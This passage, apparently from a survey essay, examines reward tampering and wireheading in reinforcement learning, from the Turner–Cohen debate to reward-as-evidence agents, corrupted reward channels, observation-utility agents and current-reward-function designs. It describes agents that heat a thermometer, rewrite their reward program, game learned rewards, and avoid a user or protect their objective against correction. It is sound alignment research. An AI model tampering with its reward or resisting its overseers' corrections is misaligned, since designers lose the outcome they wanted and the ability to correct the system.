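He now restricts the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, and he agrees that AIXI would maximise its reward. He expects trained agents to care about reward to some extent, but not as their main goal. He also accepts that if a system is already thinking about reward when it succeeds, training can strengthen those thoughts. He has since recognised that a language model could have such thoughts from the start because its training text discusses reward. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* defends a weaker version of the claim, that a policy trained with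 current methods does not necessarily act to maximise reward.

Turner's argument also depends on what the robot tries during training. If the robot tries both actions, the average update favours the lamp, since 0.9 is more than 0.7. The robot can then develop a habit of using the lamp without any concept of reward. Turner would solve this by keeping the reward button out of reach until the agent understands what pressing it would do. Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy usually require the agent to keep trying every action. Turner replies that no sensible agent in the real world would do this, because some actions would destroy it.

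### Goals that an agent has to learn as it goes

Cohen's main reply is about tasks in which an agent has to find out what counts as success. Suppose an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to guess what raises the score, test its guesses, and use what it learns. Cohen argues that this amounts to deliberately maximising reward, and that an agent that learned this strategy in games would try it elsewhere. He accepts that a chess program could play superbly without the strategy. He thinks "it believes that reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" describe the same program.

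The example shows that a capable agent may need to use reward as a guide while it acts, but not that it would be satisfied with a forged score, since it might treat the score as possibly corrupted evidence of what the designers want. Cohen argues that an agent would need a very strong initial bias to keep believing this after a forged score had brought it reward, and he expects such a bias to make agents less capable. Turner in effect expects ordinary training to produce that kind of bias, because the agent comes to care about rubbish or warm rooms before it knows anything about the reward process. Neither has shown whose expectation would hold for a highly capable learner.

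Both sides also use evolution and human behaviour as evidence. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people use contraception. Turner takes this as proof that selecting for something need not produce a desire for it. Cohen responds that evolution is slow and acts only through real lives. It has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a learning algorithm with a model of the world could train on imagined cases before they occur. This is a good reason to expect fewer such mismatches in systems trained that way, but it doesn't apply to the simple policy-gradient methods Turner has in mind.

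Most people say they would refuse a machine that gave them a lifetime of perfect experiences. Turner thinks people learn through reward to care about things like their dogs, and that these values make them reject the machine. Cohen thinks many human desires are innate, so human behavior is little guide to how pure reinforcement learners would behave. A former dopamine researcher gives a third explanation in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of Turner's claim. On this view, people pursue reward but do it badly, and the vivid thought of abandoning their families outweighs everything the machine offers. All three explanations predict the refusal, so we can't use it to tell which is right.

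In the same discussion, the writer Gwern challenges Turner more directly, arguing that policy-gradient training can itself produce a system that tracks reward. For example, a simple network with no inputs can learn to pull the left of two levers when only that one gives a reward. If training stops and the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one forever. A recurrent network, which has a memory, can be trained on the same problem with many switches and with its past rewards as input. Once training stops and its weights are fixed, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times after a switch and then changes. The training method is the same in both cases, but the second network has learned to respond to reward.

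This shows that the lack of a plan to pursue reward in a system's training method doesn't mean the system can't pursue it. But it doesn't establish that reward is the recurrent network's goal. As Gwern points out, a one-line rule that switches levers when recent rewards are too low could replace the network in this task, and few people would say that such a rule has a goal. The task also gives the network no chance to forge a reward.

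### Agents that plan over predicted reward

Reward is most plausibly a system's target when the system explicitly searches for actions with high predicted reward. Participants in the same discussion give two examples. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several answers, and a program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, searches through possible moves and favours those with a high estimated chance of winning.

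But maximising predicted reward need not involve tampering. AlphaZero works with the known rules of a game, and none of its moves can alter how the computer records the result. Best-of-n sampling only chooses among finished answers. It may pick one that exploits a flaw in the reward model, but it can't plan to change the reward model.

A planning robot in the heated room can act on its sensor. But if it has learned to predict reward only from trials with the heater, the data do not determine what it will predict for the lamp. A predictor that relies on the room's temperature predicts −0.1, while one that relies on the thermometer reading predicts 0.9. Planning to maximize predicted reward therefore doesn't determine whether the robot pursues the room's temperature or the reading. The robot can find out which prediction is right only by trying the lamp.

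Cohen's argument applies to agents that plan far ahead, have to model the physical world, and keep learning from reward as they act. Ring and Orseau's argument applies to an agent that can rewrite its own observations and maximises a reward, a goal or predictive success measured on them. Turner's argument applies to policies produced by model-free policy-gradient training, especially if they never had the chance to tamper during training. Gwern's recurrent network shows that a system trained like Turner's policies can still behave more like one of Cohen's agents.

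Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, treats the different views as competing predictions about the same training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that a desire for reward, a collection of learned habits and an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all produce behaviour that training favours. Redwood Research uses "reward-seeking" to mean a tendency to choose actions the system believes will lead to high reward, whatever the mechanism. Its January 2026 *Fitness-Seekers* argued that reward-seeking is a natural possibility because the goal is simple and leads to well-rewarded behaviour without unnecessary reasoning. The same qualities favour some closely related goals.

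*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that systems which behave identically in training can behave very differently afterwards. Suppose three robots are rewarded when a thermometer shows that the room is warm. All three learn to turn on the heater, one out of habit, one because it wants the room warm and one because it wants reward. If somebody leaves a lamp by the thermometer, only the third has a reason to heat the thermometer with it. If the heater breaks, the first keeps pressing the switch, while the second looks for another way to warm the room.

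## Reward as evidence about a hidden objective

Designers can make the agent itself uncertain about whether the room or the reading matters. Its objective then depends on a hidden parameter, θ, and it treats the reward signal as an observation that may help it work out θ, rather than as its goal.

Each possible θ has a utility function u_θ, which scores what happens. The agent starts with a probability b(θ) for each possibility and revises it after every observation o, including rewards:

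b′(θ) ∝ P(o | s, a, s′, θ) × b(θ)

It scores each action by its expected utility under these probabilities:

U(a) = Σ_θ b(θ) × E[u_θ | a]

In the heated room, suppose the robot gives probability p to "the room matters" and 1 − p to "the reading matters". Heating is worth 0.7 in either case. The lamp is worth −0.1 if the room matters and 0.9 if the reading matters, so its expected utility is

−0.1p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − p

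The lamp is better only if p is below 0.2. A robot that is 75% sure that only the reading matters will still heat the room, because heating does well under both hypotheses and the lamp under only one.

Rewards from an untouched thermometer can't change p, because both hypotheses predict them equally well. Bayes' rule multiplies p and 1 − p by the same number, which cancels. After a million such rewards, the robot's choice still depends on the p that its designers gave it.

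Whether a trial with the lamp changes p depends on how the robot thinks rewards relate to θ. If it assumes that the reward always equals the true utility, a reward of 0.9 is impossible under "the room matters", and p falls to 0. If it knows that the reward rule uses the thermometer whatever the designers want, both hypotheses predict 0.9 and p stays the same. The sensor-input model from Cohen's argument can therefore be correct about where rewards come from without determining what the robot should pursue.

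Other observations can be more informative. Suppose p is 0.15 and the owner takes the lamp away. The robot assigns this a probability of 0.8 if the room matters and 0.1 if the reading matters. Then p rises to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.085) = 0.59, and the value of using a lamp falls from 0.75 to 0.31.

### Value reinforcement learning

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that uses rewards to learn a utility function. The agent has two sets of beliefs: B(r | s), the probability that it will receive reward r in state s, and C(u), the probability that u is the true utility function. The state includes the condition of the agent's sensors. When the agent receives r in state s, it rules out every utility function that gives s a score other than r.

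With this change alone, the agent ranks actions as an ordinary reward maximiser would. Once it has ruled out the other utility functions, all those that remain give the state a utility of exactly r, so the expected utility equals the reward. In the heated room, the agent predicts that the lamp will bring a warm reading and that it will then conclude that the reading matters. It therefore values the lamp at 0.9 whatever p is, and the threshold of 0.2 no longer applies.

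The trouble is that the agent's two sets of beliefs disagree. Before subtracting the cost of the action, B gives a reward of 1 after using the lamp a probability of 1. C implies that the resulting state has a utility of 1 only with probability 1 − p. Everitt and Hutter therefore allow an action only if, in every state it might lead to,

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r

where C(r | s) is the total probability of the utility functions that give s a score of r. Under this constraint, the agent can still learn from the reward it receives, but it can't expect an action to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. In their analogy, deciding to look inside the fridge should not affect your belief about whether there is milk in it, but seeing milk should.

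They prove that the value of a permitted action is

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

with the sum running over states and utility functions. The reward has dropped out. In the heated room, the constraint forbids the lamp whenever p is above 0, and permits heating. It is stricter than the comparison of expected utilities, since at p = 0.1 the lamp is worth 0.8 and heating only 0.7.

Their own example is a chess program that can either stay in a neutral position or lose, and can also alter its reward sensor. It gives probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores a loss as −1 and 1/3 to one that scores it as 1. Both score the neutral position as 0. Without the constraint, the program loses on purpose and fixes the sensor at 1, because it would treat that reward as proof that losing is good. With the constraint, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program stays in the neutral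 position, which is worth 0.

The designers don't have to list the actions that count as tampering. In a toy experiment with 20 states and ten possible utility functions, a reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states where the sensor worked. However, the researchers had given it two states where they knew the sensor was reliable, which it used to make C consistent with B.

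The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences for future work. Under the theorem, the agent has no incentive to tamper, but it could still do so. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test in the neutral chess position because both utility functions predict 0 there. If the agent were certain that the reading was what mattered, the constraint would also permit the lamp.

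### When any reward might be wrong

Everitt and Hutter assume that rewards are accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) drops this assumption. In its model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. The corruption may come from tampering, a faulty sensor or a badly chosen reward function. One example is a boat-racing game in which a trained agent scored highly by circling a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

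An agent's *regret* is the amount of true reward it misses compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. If the rewards it observes can be corrupted in any way whatsoever, the agent can learn nothing useful from them. For every possible world, there is another in which each true reward x becomes 1 − x and the corruption function changes to cancel the difference. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it averages a true reward of 0.8 in one, it averages 0.2 in the other. Therefore, no policy can have a worst-case regret less than half that of the worst policy.

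Everitt and colleagues then make the problem easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt, many states have high true rewards, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. An agent that treats observed rewards as evidence and maximises expected true reward can still have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, the regret is 0.9, as bad as for an agent that maximises observed reward.

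Even after an agent has explored every state and settled on the one it thinks best, its observations also fit a world in which that state has the lowest true reward and the state with the lowest observed reward has a true reward of 1. This requires only two corrupt states. It is the worst case the assumptions allow, so an agent with accurate initial beliefs about corruption could still do well on average. But treating rewards as evidence provides no protection if those beliefs are wrong.

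### Getting feedback from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. If a state corrupts the reward signal, all the agent's information about that state comes through the corrupted channel. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled* feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, a robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower could go to the kitchen and ask someone there whether standing in the shower is good.

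Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state corrupts what the agent observes there. An ordinary learner observes 0 in state A and 1 in state B. The true rewards could be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1), since either observation might be wrong. With decoupled feedback, the agent can receive reports about both states while in either one. If it receives (0, 1) in both states, the true rewards must be (0, 1), because any other pair would require both states to be corrupt.

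When at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward if it gets feedback about that state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. With more than 2q reports, it can take a majority vote, because at most q reports are wrong and the correct ones all agree. Everitt and colleagues think that careful human evaluations in a laboratory, or stories that describe good and bad outcomes, could meet these conditions.

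A majority vote can't correct an evaluator who makes the same mistake everywhere. The theorem also assumes the agent always knows which state it is in, and that its actions can't change how the corruption works. The robot in the heated room has to infer its state from a thermometer, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Everitt and colleagues list hidden states and changing corruption as open problems.

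Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, is a borderline case. A person and an agent act in the same environment and share an objective that only the person knows. The agent treats the person's actions as evidence about the objective. Some AI safety researchers argued that such an agent would have no incentive to corrupt this evidence.

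Everitt and colleagues give a counterexample with two rooms. In the second room, the agent always perceives the person as trying to stay there, whatever the person does. Either the person likes that room, or the agent is misperceiving someone who wants to leave. Both explanations predict the same movements between rooms, and the agent can't get evidence about the person's preference while in the first room. If it considers misperception less likely, it will stay in the second room permanently, even if the person prefers the first. The example has to be more contrived than those for ordinary reinforcement learning, so CIRL agents may be less vulnerable.

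### Choosing at random among good options

Everitt and colleagues tested *quantilisation*, a remedy for cases where decoupled feedback is not available. A quantilising agent explores every state, then picks at random among those whose observed reward is above some threshold. If many states are good and few are corrupt, it will probably pick a good one.

In the experiments, an agent moved around a small grid. Most tiles had a reward of 0.1. One, two or four good tiles had a reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The table gives averages over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning is a standard method of estimating how much reward each action leads to. The softmax version chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimates.

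| Agent | One good tile: observed reward | One good tile: true reward | Four good tiles: observed reward | Four good tiles: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. With four good tiles, a random choice among the five high-scoring tiles should give an average true reward of 4/5 × 0.9 = 0.72, close to the quantilising agents' results. With one good tile, either threshold leaves two tiles to choose from, so the average should be 0.45. The higher threshold gave only 0.05, which suggests the program did not choose as evenly as the definition requires. Results varied a lot between runs because an agent that picked the corrupt tile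 could stay there.

### Evidentialism about reward

De Font-Reaulx, a philosopher, applied the idea of reward as evidence to people and animals in a talk in May 2026. He starts by requiring that whatever serves as reward in a mind should be simple enough for innate signals to provide, because it drives learning, and should also be something the agent ultimately tries to achieve. His proposal, evidentialism about reward, assigns the roles of learning signal and ultimate goal to different things.

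He contrasts it with two other views. One, *nativism*, identifies reward with innate signals from things like food, sex and bodily harm. This fits temporal-difference learning well, but it makes science and love mere means to more of those signals. It also implies that the best life would be spent pressing a button to produce them, whereas people regard compulsive phone scrolling as a problem and can resist it on reflection.

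The *goal-based view* identifies reward with achieving goals a person has acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. De Font-Reaulx objects that people seem to acquire such goals by learning, which already needs a target. Proving a theorem also plays a very different role in the mind from tasting calories.

On his own view, innate reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity that he calls *basic value*. The mind tries to obtain basic value and uses these signals to estimate it, much as it uses signals from the retina to estimate an object's distance. A person can also revise the estimate by reasoning. For example, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, without having tasted it.

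In the formal version, θ determines basic value. A Bayesian agent's estimates converge on the true values if its model is correct and its evidence is not systematically misleading. An agent can also do without Bayes' rule and feed the signal o straight into temporal-difference learning. In simple settings where the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state, its estimates converge on the right values if

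E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ*(s, a, s′)

where θ* is the true parameter. The signal may be noisy, but its errors must average zero for every transition. If a meal has a basic value of 0.6 and produces signals of 0.4 and 0.8 equally often, the errors cancel out. De Font-Reaulx's example of failure is an agent whose true objective is healthy eating but whose signal tracks sugar. If a sweet drink has a basic value of −0.2 and always produces a signal of 0.9, the estimate approaches 0.9, and further drinks only confirm it. A Bayesian agent that knew how sugar affected the signal could correct for it.

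De Font-Reaulx's objection to the goal-based view also raises a question about his own view. Sugar can mislead a person only if something makes healthy eating that person's true objective. He defines basic value by its role in motivation and says this does not commit him to values existing in the world. A man called Kurt might try to maximise holiness, and this would explain his behaviour even if nothing were holy. But the convergence results require a true θ*, and it is unclear what would determine one for Kurt. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* defends a similar view of reward signals and compares human values to a fictional character, whom people can learn about even though he does not physically exist. Engineers can answer the question more easily by defining θ* as whatever the designers want.

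### Would such an agent still tamper?

De Font-Reaulx claims that a rational agent of this kind would not wirehead, because doing so would mean deliberately producing misleading evidence about its own objective. He compares a manufactured reward to an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its cause.

This works in the heated room if the robot knows how the lamp affects the reward. With p = 0.5, the lamp is worth 0.4 and heating is worth 0.7. The robot would also learn nothing about θ by using the lamp, so it has no reason to try it.

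Suppose instead that the robot wrongly assumes that the reward always equals the true utility. Like Cohen's agent, it then has a reason to test the lamp. At even odds, the test is worthwhile if more than four trials remain. The robot receives 0.9, which it would receive whatever the designers wanted, but it concludes that the reading matters and never heats the room again. It applies Bayes' rule correctly at each step, but starts from a false assumption, and it never sets out to mislead itself.

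This robot differs from Everitt and Hutter's unconstrained agent, which is certain in advance that the lamp will change its mind and values the lamp for that reason. A coherent Bayesian agent can't expect its beliefs to shift in a known direction, so de Font-Reaulx can reasonably deny that the unconstrained agent is rational. That objection doesn't apply to this robot, whose only fault is a mistaken belief about its reward channel.

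A robot may use the lamp even when it fully understands what the lamp does. If p is 0.1, it prefers the lamp because it thinks the reading probably is the objective. It has not misled itself, but the designers still end up with a cold room. De Font-Reaulx's claim therefore holds for an agent that knows how its signals can go wrong and whose objective gives enough weight to something other than the signal. A temporal-difference learner that happens to try the lamp lacks this knowledge and learns only that using the lamp yields 0.9.

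### Mistaking means for ends

Sincere feedback that nobody has tampered with can also mislead. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Her choice could mean that she likes vegetables, in which case the assistant should cook them more often, or that she dislikes them but wants to stay healthy, in which case it should look for healthier ice cream.

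The standard way to learn a reward function is to ask people to compare short clips of behaviour and assume that they prefer the clip with more reward. But people may also prefer a clip because it ends in a promising position, in which case they are responding to value, the reward they expect later, as well as to reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose in this way and each clip contains a single step, the learned reward function equals the value function plus a constant. This result holds with unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not help. With longer clips, the learned function is a mixture of reward and value.

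To show how much damage this can do, they use an example with three states. The *common state* has a reward of 0, and at each step an agent that tries to leave it has a small probability ε of reaching the *instrumental goal*. That state has a reward of −1, and the agent can stay there or move on to the *terminal goal*, which has a large reward M. The agent then returns to the common state.

Suppose M = 20 and ε = 1/50. An agent that always moves on has an average reward of 0.37 per step, which is the best possible. Suppose also that the learned reward function is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal a reward of 1 instead of −1. Under the learned function, an agent that always moves on would average 0.40 per step, while one that stays at the instrumental goal would average 1. The best policy under the learned function is therefore to stay, which earns the worst possible true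 reward, −1 at every step.

A reward function learned from single-step clips is much less accurate. Relative to the common state, the instrumental goal has a value of 18.3 and the terminal goal 19.6. Treating these values as rewards makes the instrumental goal almost as attractive as the terminal goal, and the agent can stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also prove that mixing reward and value to any fixed degree, however slight, leads to the worst policy if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

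Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures where states with high rewards are hard to revisit but the states leading to them are easy to revisit or stay in. Something like this happened in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward function had to use a ladder to reach a key but stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns learned reward when patients resist a compulsion for a minute, and none after they recover. It might keep prompting patients to resist for short periods without ever curing them.

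The theorem about slight mixing applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think their exact definition of mixing is probably too narrow for real systems. Rewarding means to an end is not always harmful. Singh and colleagues' simulated animals did better when rewarded for exploring as well as eating, and some ways of rewarding progress leave the ranking of policies unchanged. In Alice's case, the mistake is to treat her choice as a report of how much she enjoys vegetables. An assistant that allowed for her beliefs about health could treat the same choice as evidence about both her tastes and her plans.

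## Objectives defined on a model of the world

Even an assistant that knew exactly what Alice wanted would need a way to score the futures it was choosing between. A reward maximiser scores a future by the reward it expects to receive in it. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) proposed an agent that instead applies its own utility function to each predicted future. He called it an observation-utility maximiser, though later writers usually call it an "observation-utility agent".

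### Running the utility function on imagined histories

Let h be the agent's actions and observations so far, and h′ a complete history that continues h. Each agent chooses the action a that maximises a sum over all such histories:

reward maximiser: Σ P(h′ | h, a) × (total of the rewards in h′)

observation-utility agent: Σ P(h′ | h, a) × U(h′)

The reward maximiser predicts the numbers that some reward process will send it, whereas the observation-utility agent runs the program U on a hypothetical history while it is planning.

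The difference shows when the heating robot has a third option. It can rewrite the program that scores its readings so that, starting with the next reading, the program always returns 10. This subtracts 0.1 from the robot's total and leaves the room cold. A reward maximiser expects 10 − 0.1 = 9.9, so it rewrites the program. An observation-utility agent scores the cold reading in that future with the present program and gets 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. Heating gets 0.7, so it heats the room. The designers need neither a penalty for rewriting the program nor a list of the ways to do it. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski calls this the "easy problem of wireheading", because one design change replaces an endless series of patches.

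The protection depends on what U contains. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) also has the agent compute its reward from its history, latest action and latest observation. It notes that the observation may include a designated reward signal, and that the function could return that signal as the reward. An observation-utility agent with such a U would again be a reward maximiser.

Even with a better U, the robot can fool itself through its thermometer. If U assigns 1 to a warm reading, using the lamp scores 0.9, more than heating does. U also takes the robot's actions as input, so the designers could have it give a lower score to any history in which the robot uses the lamp. They could not do this if a visitor held the lamp out of the robot's sight.

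Dewey also let the agent be uncertain about U. The agent then scores each future with the possible utility functions, weighted by how probable it would consider each one if that future came about. *Value learners & wireheading* explains why this is needed with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to someone who is either at home or at work. Suppose delivering to the right address scores 1, both addresses are equally likely, and finding out which is right subtracts 0.1. If the drone used its present beliefs about the objective, going to either address would score 0.5 and finding out first would score 0.4. Using the beliefs it will have after finding out, it scores that plan at 0.9.

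A weighted average of utility functions, with weights that depend on the history, is a function of the history, so the uncertain agent is formally an observation-utility agent too. It has the same resistance to rewriting and the same weakness with sensors.

### Hibbard's hidden variable

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, adds a step between the history and the score. The agent infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the variables in that model:

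u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here q is the model that best explains the history, and z is one possible sequence of its hidden states. Hibbard compares an objective defined on this model with his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he is content because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. A film on television changes what he sees without changing what he believes about the dogs.

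His main example has three variables, s, r and v, which are each true or false:

sₜ = rₜ₋₁ xor vₜ₋₁ with probability 0.99, and otherwise the opposite

rₜ = sₜ₋₁

vₜ = rₜ₋₁

"Xor" gives true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The agent sees s and v but never r. At each step it guesses the value of r and scores 1 if it is correct. It also has a delusion box, which replaces both values it sees with values the agent chooses.

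The designers cannot write r into the utility function because the agent has not yet learned a model that contains r. Instead, they describe it as "the environment variable that the agent does not observe". The agent spends a training period learning how its environment works and then looks for a variable that fits the description.

The agent can discover that a hidden variable exists. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the pairs (s, v) normally repeat a cycle of seven: 10, 00, 11, 10, 11, 01, 01. The pair 10 is sometimes followed by 00 and sometimes by 11, so the visible pair alone does not determine what comes next. If the agent switches the box on for a few steps and off again, the cycle usually resumes as if it had never stopped, so the environment must contain a variable that tracks the position in the cycle. Hibbard used a short program to test all 1,458 candidates for the simplest kind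 of rule that could produce the cycle. The only ones that fitted were the true rules and a copy with the two inputs to xor swapped.

Once it has this model, the agent leaves the box off. The box can show it anything, but r stays the same, and r decides the score. Using the box would also make the agent lose track of r, since the 1% chance of a slip at each step gradually makes old observations useless. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard puts the share of correct guesses at 0.99 with the box off and 0.5 with it on. (By the rules above, the agent could always be right with the box off, because r equals the value of s that it saw one step earlier.)

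In another example, the score depends on a variable that the agent does observe. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. An agent that watches it can predict it with certainty on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it scores 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. With the box on all the time, the agent scores 0.5.

Both results depend on the randomness. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model could predict everything without looking, so it would have no reason to keep the box off or to switch it on. Hibbard's agents also only guess at variables that their actions cannot affect, so the examples show why such an agent would avoid distorting its observations, but not what it would do if it had to change the world.

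Hibbard argues by example, without a general theorem, and acknowledges that his case assumes the designers know enough about the environment to describe what they care about before the agent has learned a model of it. In the real world, the description might be "1 when John Smith is healthy", backed by photographs and an address, and it might match nothing in the learned model, or several things. If the designers knew nothing about the environment, they could not define a model-based utility function. Hibbard argues that they would be no better off with a reward signal, since trusting one already assumes that something in the environment knows what the agent should do.

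He also proves that his agent would not choose to rewrite its utility function. The proof assumes that the agent changes its policy only for a strict gain, that it discounts the future at a constant rate, and that the environment cannot read or alter its program. The result applies to any utility function, including one that scores thermometer readings.

### Tampering with the rule and tampering with its inputs

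Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, treat rewriting the program and heating the thermometer as separate problems. In simplified notation, the reward comes from

r = R(o; Θᴿ), where o = O(s; Θᴼ)

Θᴿ is the reward function in use at the time, and Θᴼ is how observations depend on the parts of the state that matter for the task. *Reward function tampering* changes Θᴿ. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through particular moves, and a capable agent might use it to set its own score. *Input tampering* changes Θᴼ. A self-driving car that found a bug in its GPS receiver could use it to appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

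Diagrams with arrows from causes to effects can show which designs encourage tampering. An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to whatever it maximises. A path shows that an incentive is possible, and if there is no path, the diagram rules the incentive out, however capable the agent is.

Their remedy for reward function tampering is *current-reward-function optimisation*, an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. At time k, the agent scores every future state with its current reward function, replacing the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜᴿ) over future steps with the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖᴿ). Dewey's agent follows the same principle.

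When people can correct an agent's function, the agent's behavior depends on whether it takes such changes into account when it plans. In one example, an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its function rewards rocks by mistake, but the user corrects this when the agent walks past. The agent can also change the function's settings itself by moving onto certain other squares. An agent that always uses its current function might push in rocks, receive the correction, and then have to pull them out again.

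| How the agent scores its plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the reward it will receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By its present function, allowing for later changes to it | Leaves the settings alone but avoids the user |
| By its present function, as if it would never change | Neither alters the settings nor avoids the user |

An agent that foresees changes to its objective function has a reason to protect that function, even if the function is mistaken. It may have this reason even when no user is involved. *Value learners & wireheading* considers an agent that always looks N steps ahead. At the next step it will care about a moment that it ignores today, so today it would prefer its horizon to shrink to N − 1 at the next step and N − 2 at the one after. A commenter on the essay compares this to a hedonist who cares only about the next three years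 and takes out a loan due after that. In two years he will be worrying about the repayment, which spoils the plan, so he would like to stop his future self from caring.

An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function leaves its owner free to correct it, but it doesn't prepare for the correction. It might burn all the fuel to heat the room today, even though its owner is about to ask for hot water. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues think the better choice depends on whether protection or correction matters more.

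Both designs assume that the reward function is private, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise an agent might change its function to persuade others that it will cooperate. For agents that foresee changes, the researchers also assume that the function carries no information about how the world works.

An agent can also prepare for corrections by treating them as evidence about the intended objective, as the agents that learn θ do. Alternatively, it can maximise the reward function that its owners would have arrived at if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. In the rocks example, the first agent visits the user as soon as possible if it knows it can trust the correction. The second doesn't need to visit once it has learned how the user makes corrections. If the harmless policy is to go to the user and stay there, the second agent can predict that its reward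 function would then have rewarded diamonds, so it collects them. Neither agent can gain by manipulating its owners into a different objective, but either may still have a reason to seek more information about what they want, which in an extreme case could mean interrogating them.

*Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing such designs by asking whether a system that only had to flag pictures of the digit 9 would expect to gain by pressing a button that rewrote people's brains. One way to make the answer no is to have the system predict its owners' corrections with a model that leaves out the influence of its own actions. The essay concedes that this is a strange kind of doublethink, since the system may know that it has such influence.

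### Rewards computed from modelled states

These changes don't stop the lamp if the reward function takes readings as its input. Everitt and colleagues first consider a function of the whole history of actions and observations. If a fixed sequence of moves reliably completes the task, there is a function that rewards only those moves. In a version of the grid where the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera, that function would reward the agent for going one step up, one step right and stopping. But a designer who knew which moves to reward could program them directly.

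Their more practical proposal follows Hibbard. The agent summarises its history in a belief about the state, and the reward function takes this belief as input. In the heated room, the function could be the probability that the room is warm, minus a penalty for the action.

| What the robot scores | Heating | Lamp | Rewriting the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward it will receive | 0.7 | 0.9 | 9.9 |
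| Readings, with its present function | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| The modelled room, with its present function | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Only the robot in the last row has no reason to use either trick.

A belief is still computed from the history, so it cannot contain information that the history lacks. Suppose that in 5% of trials a visitor secretly warms the thermometer, and the robot knows this happens. After it has tried the heater and read "warm", the probability that the room is warm is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.994, so it scores the trial at 0.794. In one trial in 200, the robot gives this score when the heater has failed and the room is cold, so the score is wrong even though the robot has done nothing to deceive itself.

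Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent may find beliefs that the function wrongly scores as success. The beliefs must also represent the thing that matters. Training a model solely to predict observations encourages it to represent the room's temperature only if some possible future observation depends on it. In the grid, the agent can clear the fake pictures from its camera, so the real positions of the diamonds affect what it may see later. If the pictures could never come off, a model could stop representing the real diamonds without making worse predictions.

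Changes to the predictive model cause the same complication as changes to the reward function. A new model could alter how the agent scores the same history, so an agent that foresees the change may try to preserve its present model, which would give it a reason to resist learning. Planning as if the model will stay the same removes this incentive.

### Imagined states and past rewards

So far the robot has been able to run its reward function on states it only imagines. This is simple if the function returns 1 for a warm room, but if the reward depends on whether the owner will be pleased, there may be no program that can compute it.

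In *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes describes an agent with three main parts. A world model predicts what would happen, a value function evaluates whether it would be desirable, and a planner uses both to choose what to do. The value function learns from a separate reward calculator. Demski objected that the agent should have direct access to the reward calculation, because an agent that learns to predict its rewards again faces the easy problem of wireheading. He acknowledged that writing the reward function by hand is also likely to cause problems.

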